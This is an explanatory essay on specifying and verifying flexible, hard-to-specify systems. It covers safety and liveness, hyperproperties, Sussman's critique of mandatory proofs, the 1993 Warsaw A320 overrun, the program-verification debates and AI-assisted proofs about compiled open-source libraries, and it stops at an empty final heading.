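# Specifying the behaviour of flexible, hard-to-specify software and engineered systems

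## What a specification is, and which systems resist one

A specification is a statement of what a system should do, precise enough to settle whether any given behaviour is right or wrong. Engineers write specifications for radio parts, microchips, aircraft and computer programs. A formal specification is written in a language with exact mathematical meaning, and engineers can sometimes prove that a system meets it. Some systems are hard to specify because they have to work in situations their designers did not foresee, and nobody can write down in advance everything they should do. Examples include a text editor that its users keep rebuilding, a city's traffic and a program that plays chess well, though the reasons differ.

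The basic notion is a behaviour, which is one history of a system's use. Surfing Complexity's *Formal specs as sets of behaviors* (2025), a blog post for programmers, explains it with a counter that has three operations, which are add one, read the value and reset to zero. Adding one three times, reading 3, resetting, adding one and reading 1 is a correct behaviour. Adding one and then reading 4 is also a behaviour, but an incorrect one. The counter's specification is the set of all its correct behaviours. Nobody can list the whole set, because it is infinite and some of the behaviours in it never end (a user may go on reading zero forever). A specification language therefore describes the set by the permitted starting states and the permitted next steps, which together generate it.

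A system can also be described as a set of behaviours, the ones it can produce. It satisfies a specification when all of them are in the specification's set of permitted behaviours. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, write this as T ⊆ P, where T is the system's set and P is the specification's. One of their examples is the rule that a system may not write to the network after reading a file. A system violates this rule if even one of its runs reads a file and later writes to the network.

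Verification means showing that a system, or a model of it, meets its specification in every case covered, whereas testing checks only a sample of cases. For example, one might verify that reading the counter never yields a negative number. That requirement is a partial specification because it rules out some bad behaviour without determining all behaviour. A counter that reads 5, adds one and then reads 3 would satisfy it despite being faulty.

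Refinement is the same inclusion between two specifications. One specification refines another when it permits only behaviours the other also permits. An engineer might first specify a queue by the order in which items come out, then refine that into a description of an array that stores them. Anything true of every behaviour of the first specification is also true of every behaviour of the second, so the engineer can move towards running code in small steps and check each one.

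Computer scientists sort requirements on behaviour into two kinds. A safety property prohibits something bad, such as two processes using the same printer at the same moment. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the program halting. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave liveness a precise definition, under which every finite beginning of an execution has some continuation that satisfies the property. A violation of a safety property, by contrast, happens at an identifiable point, and no continuation can put it right. An observer can therefore detect a safety violation when it happens, but someone watching a program that has not yet halted cannot conclude from this whether it ever will.

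Alpern and Schneider also proved that every set of behaviours is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For any specification P, let S be the smallest safety property that contains it, and let L be the set of all behaviours except those in S but outside P. The intersection of S and L is then exactly P. L is a liveness property because otherwise some finite beginning would have no continuation in L, so all its continuations would lie in S and outside P. Removing them from S would leave a smaller safety property that still contains P, which contradicts the choice of S as the smallest.

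### Sorting a list

Sorting is the usual first exercise in specification, and the obvious requirement, that the output be in order, is not enough. In the essay *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, Wayne makes this requirement precise for a list of integers: whenever position i comes before position j, the number at i is at most the number at j. A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list meets this specification, because the empty list has no positions and so no pair of them can be out of order.

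A second clause fixes this by requiring the output to be a rearrangement of the input. This clause is just as weak on its own, because a program that returns its input unchanged satisfies it. Together, the two clauses are sufficient. For the input 3, 1, 3, they permit only 1, 3, 3. A program that removes duplicates and returns 1, 3 satisfies the first clause but fails the second.

The specification is now complete, meaning it fixes the output for every input, but only because it sorts integers. *Djinnlang* (2026) describes a programming language in which a person writes the specification and a language model inside the compiler writes the code. To show that the sorting specification has a single answer, the model must prove that "at most" is a total order on integers, which requires, among other things, that two items which are each at most the other be the same item. This is not true of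 employees sorted by age, since two forty-year-olds are different people and the specification allows them in either order. Someone printing a list of ages will not care, but someone who has already sorted the staff by surname will want ties left in surname order and has to add a clause to get it.

Completeness also depends on what counts as behaviour. Neither clause limits running time, so a program that tries every possible arrangement until it finds one in order satisfies both. For a list of twenty different numbers, at a billion arrangements a second, it could take about 77 years.

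So a specification is complete only with respect to a chosen set of observations, and engineers often deliberately settle for a partial one. This can be sensible even where a complete specification exists. Wayne points out that one can prove that a sorting routine never runs forever and never writes outside its own memory, without proving that its output is in order. Those two properties are easier to prove than the ordering, and they rule out some of the worst failures.

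### Legal chess and good chess

A sorting program takes one input, returns one output and stops. In the 1980s, the computer scientists David Harel and Amir Pnueli called such programs transformational and contrasted them with reactive programs, which keep running and exchange inputs and outputs with the world. Flight-control software is reactive. A chess program is too, to a small degree, because it responds to its opponent's moves.

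The MIT computer scientist Gerald Jay Sussman uses a chess program as an example in *Building Robust Systems* (2007), an essay on designing systems that cope with the unexpected. He observes in a footnote that one can specify that the program plays a legal game, but asks how anyone would even start to specify that it plays well.

Playing only legal moves is a safety property. A referee with the rulebook and a record of the game so far can check each move when a player makes it, and no later move can undo a violation. The referee does not need to know who the opponent is or how the game will end.

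Good play cannot be checked this way. The result comes only at the end of the game, and Holland (2006) notes in *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems* that in games of strategy it gives little information about which earlier moves mattered. Both strong and weak players win some games and lose others, so no single game shows how well a program plays. That is a property of its results taken together.

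This puts good play in a class of requirements that Clarkson and Schneider studied for other reasons. They call a requirement on the whole set of a system's runs a hyperproperty. As Wayne explains in *Hypermodeling Hyperproperties*, "the maximum response time is under 10 milliseconds" is a safety property of a web service, because one slow response refutes it. A limit on the average response time over all possible runs is a hyperproperty. A run with long delays may be acceptable if such runs are rare, so it can't be judged without the others. Refinement preserves ordinary properties but not every hyperproperty. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a system unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, and the possible outputs reveal nothing about the secret. A version that always outputs the secret bit is a valid refinement, but it leaks the secret. Similarly, if a chess program that varies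 its openings is restricted to one, every game it plays remains legal, but opponents can now prepare for it.

Hyperproperties are still exact mathematical objects, so Sussman's question has answers. One is to require the program to score at least 60% against fifty named programs at a fixed time limit. That is precise and anyone can test it, but it does not cover a fifty-first opponent, which may have been built to exploit this program. Another answer is to require perfect play. Chess is a finite game, so every position has a definite value (win, draw or loss) when both sides play as well as possible, and the program can be required never to make a move that worsens the value of its position. This makes it possible in principle to check each move again. But chess has too many positions for any existing computer to produce a full table of values, and the requirement permits a program that steers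 every level position into a draw against a beginner, which few people would call playing well.

The requirements for legal play and good play differ mostly in the range of situations over which they have to hold. The rules of chess determine which moves are legal, but the list of possible opponents is open-ended. A specification of good play therefore has to either pick some opponents or fall back on an ideal that nobody can compute and that only roughly matches what people want.

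### Complex adaptive systems

Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, also pointed out that chess has fewer than a dozen rules, yet players still find new patterns in it after hundreds of years. Holland studied complex adaptive systems, in which the rules themselves also change. These are defined as systems with many components, often called agents, that interact and adapt or learn. Markets, ecosystems and the immune system are standard examples.

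Holland lists four shared features. The agents act in parallel, sending and receiving many signals. Their actions are conditional, so an agent takes a certain action if a certain signal is present. Groups of rules serve as modules, which an agent can combine to handle a new situation without having a separate rule for it. The agents also change over time, mostly in ways that improve their performance.

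In a 2009 book, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who works on complexity, instead defines a complex system as a large network of components with simple rules and no central control, which gives rise to complex collective behaviour, sophisticated information processing and adaptation. *Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Complex Adaptive Systems* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) adopts this definition and adds the features that the literature usually names, including nonlinearity (effects out of proportion to their causes), layers of organisation, order that arises without a designer, and emergent properties, which belong to the whole and to none of its parts.

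The two definitions differ on whether the parts of a system must themselves adapt. Holland's agents learn, while Mitchell's components may follow simple fixed rules as the whole adapts. The glossary entry *complex system* from Complexity Explorer, a site of the Santa Fe Institute, also attributes adaptation to the system. An engineer can at least specify fixed parts exactly and then ask what they do together, but a specification of a part that rewrites its own rules may be out of date before anyone finishes checking it.

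Researchers disagree about what makes a system complex and whether the term can be defined. Mazzocchi (2025), in *An Investigation Into the Notion of Complex Systems*, reports that some count a double pendulum, which has two moving parts, as complex, that some complex systems have linear dynamics, and that some authors would reserve the word "adaptive" for biology. Mazzocchi gives up on necessary and sufficient conditions and proposes a family of types without a common essence. Žižka, Rossi and Pitner (2023), in *Towards a Definition of Complex Software System*, instead list conditions for software, dividing them into necessary and merely typical ones. One necessary condition is that order emerges from disorder instead of being built in, though they concede that it is not obvious how to apply this to software. Mitchell said in Snodgrass's *An Interview with Melanie Mitchell* (2011) that a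 formal definition was not yet possible because words such as "adaptive" and "emergent" had no precise meaning. The lack of a definition did not trouble Holland, because biology advances without a sharp definition of "life" or "species".

Holland's attitude seems right for research but helps less with verification, where somebody has to define the system exactly before proving anything about it. A workable compromise is to use the term for systems of many interacting parts that have no central control and whose joint behaviour changes with experience or surroundings, and to expect borderline cases.

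### Complicated, complex, adaptive, flexible

People use these four words almost interchangeably, but they refer to different obstacles. A jet engine is complicated because it has thousands of parts, but each part has a fixed job in the design, and engineers can state how much thrust the engine must deliver under which conditions. *The PoCSverse Manifesto*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Vermont, classes mechanical watches and airplanes as complicated and notes that engineered systems can be highly robust without being adaptable. It adds that planes can become complex, so the boundary between complicated and complex is not sharp.

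City traffic is complex. No driver intends a jam, and no one directs all the drivers. It is easy to specify that two crossing streets never both have a green light, but much harder to specify that traffic flows well, for the same reasons as in chess. Traffic is also mildly adaptive, because drivers learn which roads to avoid. The immune system is thoroughly adaptive. An infection or a vaccine changes how it responds for years, and it encounters germs that did not exist when its basic machinery evolved.

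Emacs is a text editor from the 1970s that users extend by writing new commands. Sussman names it as a rare program that has evolved gracefully as computers and its users' expectations changed. It is a flexible system, which means that people can use it or easily alter it for situations its designers did not anticipate. Sussman's related term, robustness, means acceptable behaviour over a wider range of situations than the designers planned for. One can specify what Emacs does today when a user presses a key. But even though Emacs does not learn by itself or contain many agents, a complete specification of it as it will be in ten years would have to include commands that nobody has thought of.

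### Principle, cost and habit

Sussman holds that systems get harder to specify in advance as they grow more complex. This difficulty has several sources, which call for different remedies. Some obstacles are matters of principle, where a theorem shows that no method can do what one hoped. Others come from the amount of labour required. Wayne cites IronFleet, a Microsoft project that produced 5,000 lines of verified code in 3.7 person-years, or about four lines a day. Such labour can be reduced, and *Djinnlang* attempts this by giving a language model the coding and proving that people used to do. Other obstacles are habits. Sussman complains of a programming culture that treats many techniques for building flexible software as "dangerous or dirty", and argues that the custom of requiring proofs makes software brittle.

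Some obstacles to specifying flexible systems may be matters of principle, while others come from limited resources or habit. Perfect play in chess has an exact definition, so it can be specified in principle, but checking a program against that definition takes more computation than anyone has. Even unlimited computation would not settle whether the program's owner wanted perfect play.

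## Sussman's argument that requiring proofs makes software brittle

Sussman's complaint about the custom of requiring proofs rests on an argument that he published in 2007 and repeated almost word for word in a textbook, Hanson and Sussman's *Software Design for Flexibility* (2021). It has four steps:

1. Robust systems have to work in situations that their designers did not foresee.
2. General properties of general mechanisms are usually harder to prove than special properties of special mechanisms in restricted circumstances.
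3. So a rule that engineers must prove everything before using it encourages them to make each part as specialised as possible, because this simplifies the proofs.
4. Specialised parts fail when circumstances change, so the rule makes systems brittle.

Requiring proofs also restricts how people use existing parts. A part might work well in a new situation, but nobody may use it there until somebody has proved that it does. Sussman wants engineers to be free to use a method "on a tight leash, outside of its proven domain".

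Sussman objects to requiring proofs, but he calls proofs themselves "wonderful when available" and essential for critical components such as garbage collectors. A garbage collector finds memory that a program no longer needs and frees it for reuse. If it frees memory that is still in use, any program that depends on it can go wrong in ways its author will struggle to trace. The blog post *On Flexible Systems* (2016) quotes a milder version of the argument from a later talk. There, Sussman proposes giving up some proofs of correctness and some speed for flexibility, and says this is "often the right path".

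### What biology does without proofs

Sussman draws most of his evidence from living things, which cope with injury and change although nobody has proved that they will. One source of this resilience is redundancy, or having more of the same thing than is needed. A person can manage with one kidney because two can do far more than the body requires. Another source is degeneracy, or having several different ways to do one job. The body can get energy from carbohydrates, fats or proteins, each by its own chemical route. The genetic code has 64 three-letter "words" for only about 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, so many mutations don't change the protein. Degeneracy also helps a species evolve. If one route stops working, the animal can live on the others, and later mutations can change the unused route without being fatal.

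Another mechanism is generate and test. Microtubules are protein rods that help a cell keep its shape. The cell constantly grows them in all directions, and many are wasted because they fall apart unless they happen to reach a stabiliser in the cell membrane. The positions of the stabilisers therefore determine the cell's shape, but the process that grows the rods does not depend on those positions. A mutation can alter the growth process or the stabilisers' positions without a matching change in the other.

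Every cell in an organism carries the same genome, and a signal from a neighbouring cell only enables or blocks behaviours that the genome already contains. Evolution can therefore change how one kind of cell responds to a signal without changing the mechanism that sends it.

Sussman also points out that the human genome holds about a gigabyte, far less than the specifications of a major operating system and much too little to list the brain's connections. A rough calculation supports the point about connections. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, so identifying one takes about 36 bits. Identifying the neuron at the far end of each of some 100 trillion connections would take around 450 terabytes. Sussman thinks the parts of the brain probably learn to communicate through shared experience, which is one reason a human takes years to become fully functional.

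All this shows that a complex system can work without anyone spelling out every detail, but it is weaker evidence against specifications. A genome is more like a program than a specification, because it helps to build an organism but does not determine which organisms would be acceptable. In generate and test, the test contains the requirement, and software engineers can use the same division to make proof easier. A program can sort a list by any method, even one that nobody understands, if a small checker then confirms that the output meets the sorting specification. Engineers need to prove only that the checker is correct. This guarantees that the system never returns a wrong answer, but not that it will ever return an answer.

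### Does requiring proofs lead to narrow parts?

The argument depends on being able to tell robust systems from brittle ones. Wozniak (2022), in *Software Design for Flexibility: a review*, complains that the book never seriously defines a "truly robust system" and gives only one software example, Emacs. Wozniak argues that if a system is robust because it keeps up with new computers and new users, then the GCC compiler, Linux, Windows and macOS also qualify. The fact that developers adapted those systems does not distinguish them from Emacs, which people also adapted.

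Sussman's 2007 essay defines robustness by how a system behaves in unplanned situations, but adds that the most robust systems are those that people can easily modify, which is a different property. Cunningham's *Position Statement* (1994) used "flexibility" only for ease of modification, defining it as the ability to make unforeseen changes in a timely way. The difference matters for proof because programmers can redo the affected parts of a proof when they change a system, but not when a running system meets an unforeseen situation. When they do change the system, the question is how much work redoing the proof takes.

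Sussman gives no cases of engineers building narrow parts because proofs were required. Most software has never had a formal proof, including most of the software that people call brittle, so brittleness must have other causes. Sussman himself names the pursuit of efficiency as one. Wozniak brings up "you aren't gonna need it", a principle of Extreme Programming. Its followers avoid building for future needs because the extra code takes time to write and test and may never be useful. A commenter in *Book Club*, an online discussion of the textbook, points out that building general parts also takes foresight. A role-playing game's developer can make it easy to add new dungeons and character classes, but only after guessing that people will want to add them.

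Sussman is probably right that general proofs are usually harder, but he concedes that generalising a problem sometimes makes the proof simple. For example, a proof that a routine sorts integers needs only a few facts about "at most", such as that if a is at most b and b is at most c, then a is at most c. The same proof works for words, dates and any other items with such an order, including kinds of data that nobody has invented yet. Even the proof for integers covers infinitely many lists that no designer looked at. A proof can therefore cover situations that nobody foresaw individually, but it gives no protection where its assumptions are false.

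Stating those assumptions can make reuse safer. Sussman wants users to be able to extend arithmetic to new kinds of data, and he warns that a program may then fail if it relies on ab = ba. For example, a program that computes (a + b)² as a² + 2ab + b² is right for all numbers but wrong for many matrices. Sussman doubts that one can prove much about such a program beyond its working on the original types. But the proof for numbers has to use ab = ba. An engineer who states this as an assumption gets a proof for every kind of data that satisfies it and the other rules used, and knows not to use the program on matrices.

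Precise specifications can also make parts more tolerant and more widely usable, as they do in the electronics that Sussman admires. In TTL, the standard family of logic chips, a chip sending a 0 must keep its output at or below 0.4 volts, while a chip receiving a 0 must accept anything up to 0.8 volts. The gap absorbs electrical noise. TTL chips also come in versions that differ in speed and power consumption but not in function, so a designer can work out a circuit first and choose the version later. Sussman answers that the interfaces of software components are enormously more complicated. This is true, but it means that specifications are harder to write, not that proofs make parts narrow.

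Accepting more than a specification allows has a mixed record in software. The textbook repeatedly cites Postel's law, a maxim from the early internet: "be conservative in what you do, be liberal in what you accept from others". Allman explains in *The Robustness Principle Reconsidered* that the law was meant to help programs work together, particularly where specifications were ambiguous or incomplete. Wozniak replies that security specialists have wanted to rethink the law for over a decade. If a firewall and the server behind it interpret a malformed message differently, an attacker may be able to get a forbidden request past the firewall.

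### The damaged autopilot

Sussman's main example of a harmful restriction is an autopilot. Suppose engineers have proved that it flies an intact aircraft safely, and the aircraft then suffers damage they did not anticipate. The proof no longer applies, but Sussman wants the autopilot to make "a good-faith attempt" to keep flying safely. An autopilot allowed to act only in situations covered by a proof would have to switch off, perhaps causing a crash it could have prevented.

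On an aircraft with a crew, the pilots can take over, and the National Academy of Engineering's *Frontiers of Engineering* (2011) describes them as the fallback when automation is insufficient. Without a crew, switching off when no proof covers the situation is still an action, and possibly the worst one available. A rule of doing nothing without a proof is cautious only if the system can stop safely, as a payment system can by holding a transfer until someone looks at it.

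Designers can also foresee more failures. A Boeing pilot quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation says the 787's autopilot stays engaged even if both engines fail, using power from a small emergency turbine. Other engineers are trying to handle damage that nobody listed in advance. In 2009, Captain Chesley "Sully" Sullenberger landed an Airbus A320 on the Hudson River after a bird strike disabled both engines. In *Virtual Sully*, Sha, Hovakimyan and colleagues describe an autopilot for such emergencies. It would estimate what the damaged aircraft can still do, check whether the planned flight is still possible and, if not, plan another.

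Aerospace America reports that, in a NASA test of a related idea, researchers deliberately put a model aircraft into unstable flight under the control of software that had no aerodynamic model of it beforehand. The aircraft pitched up and down for less than two seconds and then levelled off. This is far from proof that such software is safe in an airliner, but it suggests that engineers can build the kind of general mechanism Sussman wants.

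A mechanism like this can still have a specification. One requirement might be that the autopilot never commands a manoeuvre beyond the limits it currently estimates for the aircraft. This requirement is precise and applies to any kind of damage. Engineers could try to prove that the software meets it, but a proof would not show that the estimates are right.

Sha's earlier Simplex design provides something like Sussman's tight leash. A capable but unproved controller flies the aircraft, while a monitor checks that a simple, proved controller could still recover from the aircraft's current state. If recovery is about to become impossible, the simple controller takes over. Engineers can experiment with software they cannot verify, because the proved controller limits the harm. But the monitor relies on a model of the aircraft, and serious damage can make that model wrong. The simple controller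 may then take over an aircraft it cannot fly. Simplex therefore works well for unproved software in a known aircraft, but not for the damaged aircraft in Sussman's example.

Pilots have argued over a similar restriction on themselves. The A320 introduced envelope protection to Airbus airliners, in which the flight computers stop the pilot from exceeding certain limits. The Flight Safety Foundation (2007) recalls that some pilots wanted to be able to risk pulling the wings off if the alternative was hitting something. But a pilot with this protection can pull back as hard as possible without having to judge where the limit is. A proof that the computers enforce the limit would not show whether more lives are saved with the protection or without it.

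### When the specification is wrong

In *Conscientious Software*, Gabriel and Goldman also distrust static specifications, but for a different reason. A program can meet its specification and still fail because the specification was wrong. They report that Tandem Computers, which built computers to keep running despite faults, found that many failures came from faulty specifications. This is weak evidence, because they give no figures or reference.

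Gabriel and Goldman's explanation of how such faults arise is more persuasive. When a disk drive on a spacecraft spins up, it draws power, gives off heat and acts as a gyroscope. Engineers who specify the power supply, cooling and steering separately could easily miss one of these effects. Gabriel and Goldman also cite an estimate that a design can add 50 times as many implicit requirements as the original problem had. In his later essay *Design Beyond Human Abilities*, Gabriel (2008) predicts that the largest systems will have inconsistent requirements, because unconnected groups will write them at different times. No system can satisfy contradictory requirements, so nobody could verify such a system against all of them at once.

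A wrong specification is a reason to doubt that a proof covers what matters, but it does not show that requiring proofs makes software brittle. Gabriel and Goldman argue for that claim by quoting the computer scientist Martin Rinard, who argues that trying to eliminate every error produces software that cannot handle an error when one occurs anyway. Gabriel and Goldman want programs to test themselves continually and repair the damage they find.

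Gabriel and Goldman present the garbage collector, the same component that Sussman singles out for proof, as a model of repair in place of perfection. The first implementers of the programming language Lisp let programs abandon memory without releasing it, waited until no free memory was left, and then reclaimed what they could. But the garbage collector also illustrates the benefit of a reliable core, since programmers can be careless about memory only if the collector works correctly.

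Gabriel and Goldman also want part of a system to remain correct and predictable, namely the code that does the system's work, such as banking. They would keep it separate from the code that maintains the system's health, which must not harm it. They want to write the maintenance code in a language so limited that no program in it can crash. Rinard and colleagues make a similar distinction within a video player. If the player misreads the data that describes the video, it may show nothing, whereas an error in drawing the picture usually only makes it look worse. Engineers who can prove only part of the player correct could choose the code that reads that data.

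Sussman suggests borrowing degeneracy by having several teams independently write programs for the same task, then running them all and comparing or voting on the results. Such voting assumes that the programs' errors are independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in 1986, using programs that students at two universities had written from a single specification. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Gabriel and Goldman object that real diversity would also require different languages and specifications, and teams that did not know about each other, though they admit that even this might not make the combined answer more reliable.

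### Fatal mutations

Sussman accepts that programs used beyond their original purpose will sometimes fail badly. "Some mutations will be fatal", he writes, but one must weigh this against the consequences of not trying the program when nothing else is available. A species can survive even when fatal mutations kill many individuals. Krakauer, in *Robustness in Biological Systems*, lists purging, the removal of faulty parts, among the mechanisms that make living things robust. But an aircraft's passengers need that particular aircraft to keep working, even if the model would survive its loss.

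The comparison works better where a failed trial does little harm. A web company can run each request in a short-lived process and discard the process if it crashes, and a designer can crash a simulated aircraft a million times. The comparison works badly where every copy is the same, a danger Sussman describes when he criticises running the same software nearly everywhere. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A species with varied members might have lost some of them to such a change, but these machines all ran the same security software, and the update reached them within hours.

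## From a proof to the running machine and its surroundings

A proof about a program applies to a mathematical model of that program, which can differ from what runs. If an engineer models the counter from the earlier example as a whole number, a short proof shows that it never goes negative. But many programs store a counter in 32 bits, one of which marks the sign, and on most processors adding one to 2,147,483,647 then gives −2,147,483,648. The proof is correct for whole numbers, which have no maximum, but it doesn't cover a counter limited to 32 bits.

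In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) list two questions that a proof checker cannot answer, whether the model accurately represents the program and whether the specification expresses what people want. Their employer sells verification services, but their examples are specific enough to check. The SysMoBench team, which tests how well AI models describe real software, asked Anthropic's model Claude for a formal specification of part of Etcd, a database that uses a method called Raft to keep copies of its data in agreement. Claude returned essentially the specification from the appendix of the original Raft paper. This specification passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Specifications from leading AI models scored near 100% on syntax but only about 46% on conformance to the code.

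A proof about a model like that may still help engineers find bugs, but it does not carry over to the program. Engineers can narrow the gap between model and program by using fixed rules to translate code into mathematics, or by reasoning directly about the machine instructions that a compiler produces. Claims about what happens outside the machine need a separate argument.

### Requirement, domain assumptions and specification

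The computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out the form of that argument in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). They write it as

S, K ⊢ R

which means that anyone who accepts S and K can derive R. R is the requirement, a statement about what people want to be true in the world. It may mention things that the machine cannot detect. S is the specification of the machine, and it may mention only what happens at the boundary, such as sensor readings and commands. K contains the domain assumptions, which are statements about how the world behaves whatever the machine does. Zave and Jackson also require S and K to be consistent with each other, because anything at all follows from a contradiction, including R.

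A proof that a program is correct shows that the machine meets S. The derivation of R shows that meeting S is enough to satisfy R if K is true, but neither the proof nor the derivation shows that K is true.

The landing of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 at Warsaw on 14 September 1993 is a standard example. An airliner slows down partly by reversing its engines' thrust and by opening its ground spoilers, which are panels on the wings that destroy lift and so press the wheels onto the runway. Either can be disastrous in flight. In 1991 a thrust reverser had opened on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 while it was climbing away from Bangkok, and all 223 people on board died. The A320's computers therefore blocked both devices until the aircraft was on the ground. No sensor measures "on the ground" directly, so the computers inferred it from the load on the landing gear and the speed of the wheels. In a simplified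 form, the argument for the spoilers was this:

- R: the spoilers can open when the aircraft is on the ground, and only then.
- K: the aircraft is on the ground when both main landing-gear legs carry at least 6.3 tonnes or the wheels on both sides turn faster than 72 knots, and only then. The sensors report both quantities accurately.
- S: the computers release the spoilers when the sensors report that load or that wheel speed, and only then.

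R follows from S and K, but K was false in this landing. The crew expected a crosswind and came in fast and slightly banked, but the wind had shifted and was blowing from behind. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left wheels touched down nine seconds later, at about 1,500 metres. The runway was covered in water, on which wheels can slide without spinning up. For those nine seconds the aircraft was on the ground by any ordinary standard, yet neither condition held. The computers did what S required. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway into an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died.

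The Polish investigators put the crew's decisions first among the causes and listed the braking logic as a contributing factor, so a better K might not have saved the flight by itself. Airbus later changed S by reducing the required load to 2 tonnes per leg, so that S relied on an assumption that would fail less often. Adding a sensor, such as a radio altimeter, could also help, but inferring "on the ground" from an altimeter reading would require another domain assumption.

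Writing K down is useful even though nobody can prove it. The words "and only then" prompt an engineer to ask how an aircraft could be on a runway with too little load on one leg and its wheels not turning, which a pilot could have answered. This works for situations somebody can think of. Sussman's damaged autopilot is harder because its K includes a model of an intact aircraft, and nobody can list every way an aircraft might stop matching that model.

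### The dispute over proofs of programs

Critics of program verification have attacked this chain at different points. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis questioned whether anyone should believe the proofs. They noted that mathematicians often publish faulty proofs. A theorem becomes credible because other mathematicians read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the result in their own work, which exposes errors. This happens only if the proof is interesting and short enough to read. They argued that proofs about programs are long and dull, so nobody will read them, and such proofs never earn the trust that theorems do.

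Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of proving programs correct, called an early version of the paper "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". Leslie Lamport objected in a letter that a theorem either follows from the axioms or does not, and that an election cannot decide which. A more practical reply is that a computer can check the proof. De Millo and colleagues had anticipated this and answered that a programmer who sees "verified" on a screen still does not know how the program behaves outside the limits of its specification.

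Proof assistants have largely met the objection about reading. People or AI systems write proofs in these programs, and a small core, the kernel, checks every step. Many people use and examine the same kernel, so the social process can focus on it instead of starting again for each proof. The answer about the word "verified" still stands, because the kernel checks only the proof, not the choice of theorem.

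Brian Cantwell Smith was concerned with the world outside the machine. His main example in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), written for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, is a false alarm of 5 October 1960. The American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland indicated many Soviet missiles heading for the United States because the moon had risen and was reflecting the radar's signals. The officers who assessed the alarm doubted it, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

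Smith argues that a program can be correct and still start a war. Every program relies on a model of the world, and every model leaves things out. A proof of correctness compares a program with a specification, and both are written in terms of the model. Mathematics has a good theory of how descriptions relate to models but none of how models relate to the world. But the system acts in the world itself, including the parts that the model omits.

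Smith doesn't deny that models are necessary, so the fact that people cross bridges designed with models doesn't refute his argument. Engineers can add what they have learned to K, as anyone designing a radar after 1960 could add the moon, but doing so doesn't show them what else is missing. His argument supports having some check that does not share the system's model, without weakening the case for proof. The officers provided such a check when they took account of Khrushchev's travel plans.

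The philosopher James Fetzer went furthest, arguing in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that no proof can guarantee how a program will perform, even in theory. A proof shows that one statement follows from others. It can establish facts about an abstract machine because the axioms define what that machine does. A real computer is a physical object, so claims about what it will do depend on observation, and future observations may always differ from past ones.

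Ten computer scientists, including several who worked on verification, wrote to the journal that the article was "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They also complained that Fetzer had refuted a claim nobody in the field was making. That was true of most researchers, but such claims did appear in sales material. A British defence laboratory designed a microprocessor called Viper and promoted it as formally proved. Avra Cohn, who did much of the proof work, pointed out in 1989 that the proofs related one description of the chip to another and did not cover the physical chip. Charter Technologies, a company that had licensed the design, sued the Ministry of Defence in 1991 over the claims made for it, but collapsed before a court could rule.

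Fetzer's conclusion is correct, and it also applies to any calculation about a physical object. But it doesn't settle how much of the gap between a requirement and the hardware a proof can cover. In 1988 a typical proof stopped at an algorithm or a program's source code. By late 2026 AI systems were proving theorems about widely used compiled code.

### No crashes at 239 entry points

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, published a study of ordinary open-source software. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 libraries. All are in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing.

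A fuzz test is a small program that passes arbitrary bytes to one of a library's functions, its entry point, and watches for a crash. A fuzzer runs it millions of times on different inputs. Whoever writes such a test assumes that no input, however malformed, should make the library crash. The study converted this assumption into theorems for 239 entry points. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each theorem states that the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer put in the code). The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of fuzzing could try them all.

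OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the specifications were converted automatically from the tests. No expert had to work out from scratch what each library was supposed to do. A reviewer can concentrate on the conversion and the model of the machine, which all the theorems share, though a careless test still gives a weak theorem. Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof in Rocq, a proof assistant. The proof for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines, or roughly 33 lines per instruction.

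Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes for them. One bug was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data, and an attacker can sometimes use this to take control.

An earlier case shows why random testing overlooks such errors. In February 2026 Carlini, Lucas and colleagues described how Claude had found a flaw in CGIF, a library for GIF images. CGIF reserved memory on the assumption that compressed data is always smaller than the original, which is almost always true. But GIF's compression method keeps a fixed-size table, and the compressor inserts an extra marker to clear the table whenever it fills up. An input that fills the table often enough comes out longer than it went in and overflows the buffer. Tests could run every line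 and branch of CGIF without producing such an input. Someone trying to prove that CGIF never overflows would fail, because they would have to prove the assumption about size.

The theorems hold for a modelled computer with a RISC-V processor running Linux. Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, which have more complex instruction sets. The study used musl, a small version of the standard C library, whereas most Linux systems use the larger glibc. The model leaves out programs that do several things at once, libraries that load while a program is running, and hardware faults.

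These differences are considerable. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, compares two versions of a routine that tests whether two pieces of text are equal. The musl version for RISC-V has 14 instructions, 4 of them jumps. The version that glibc chose for one modern x86 processor has 316, 45 of them jumps. A program may have a bug with one version but not with the other. Leip, who works for the security company Zellic, reports a proof covering a complete run of an x86 program with glibc, about six weeks after the project began. The proof assumes one specific processor and that requests to the operating system for memory never fail. It also allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up, before the program's own code runs.

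### Signal's protocol in compiled code

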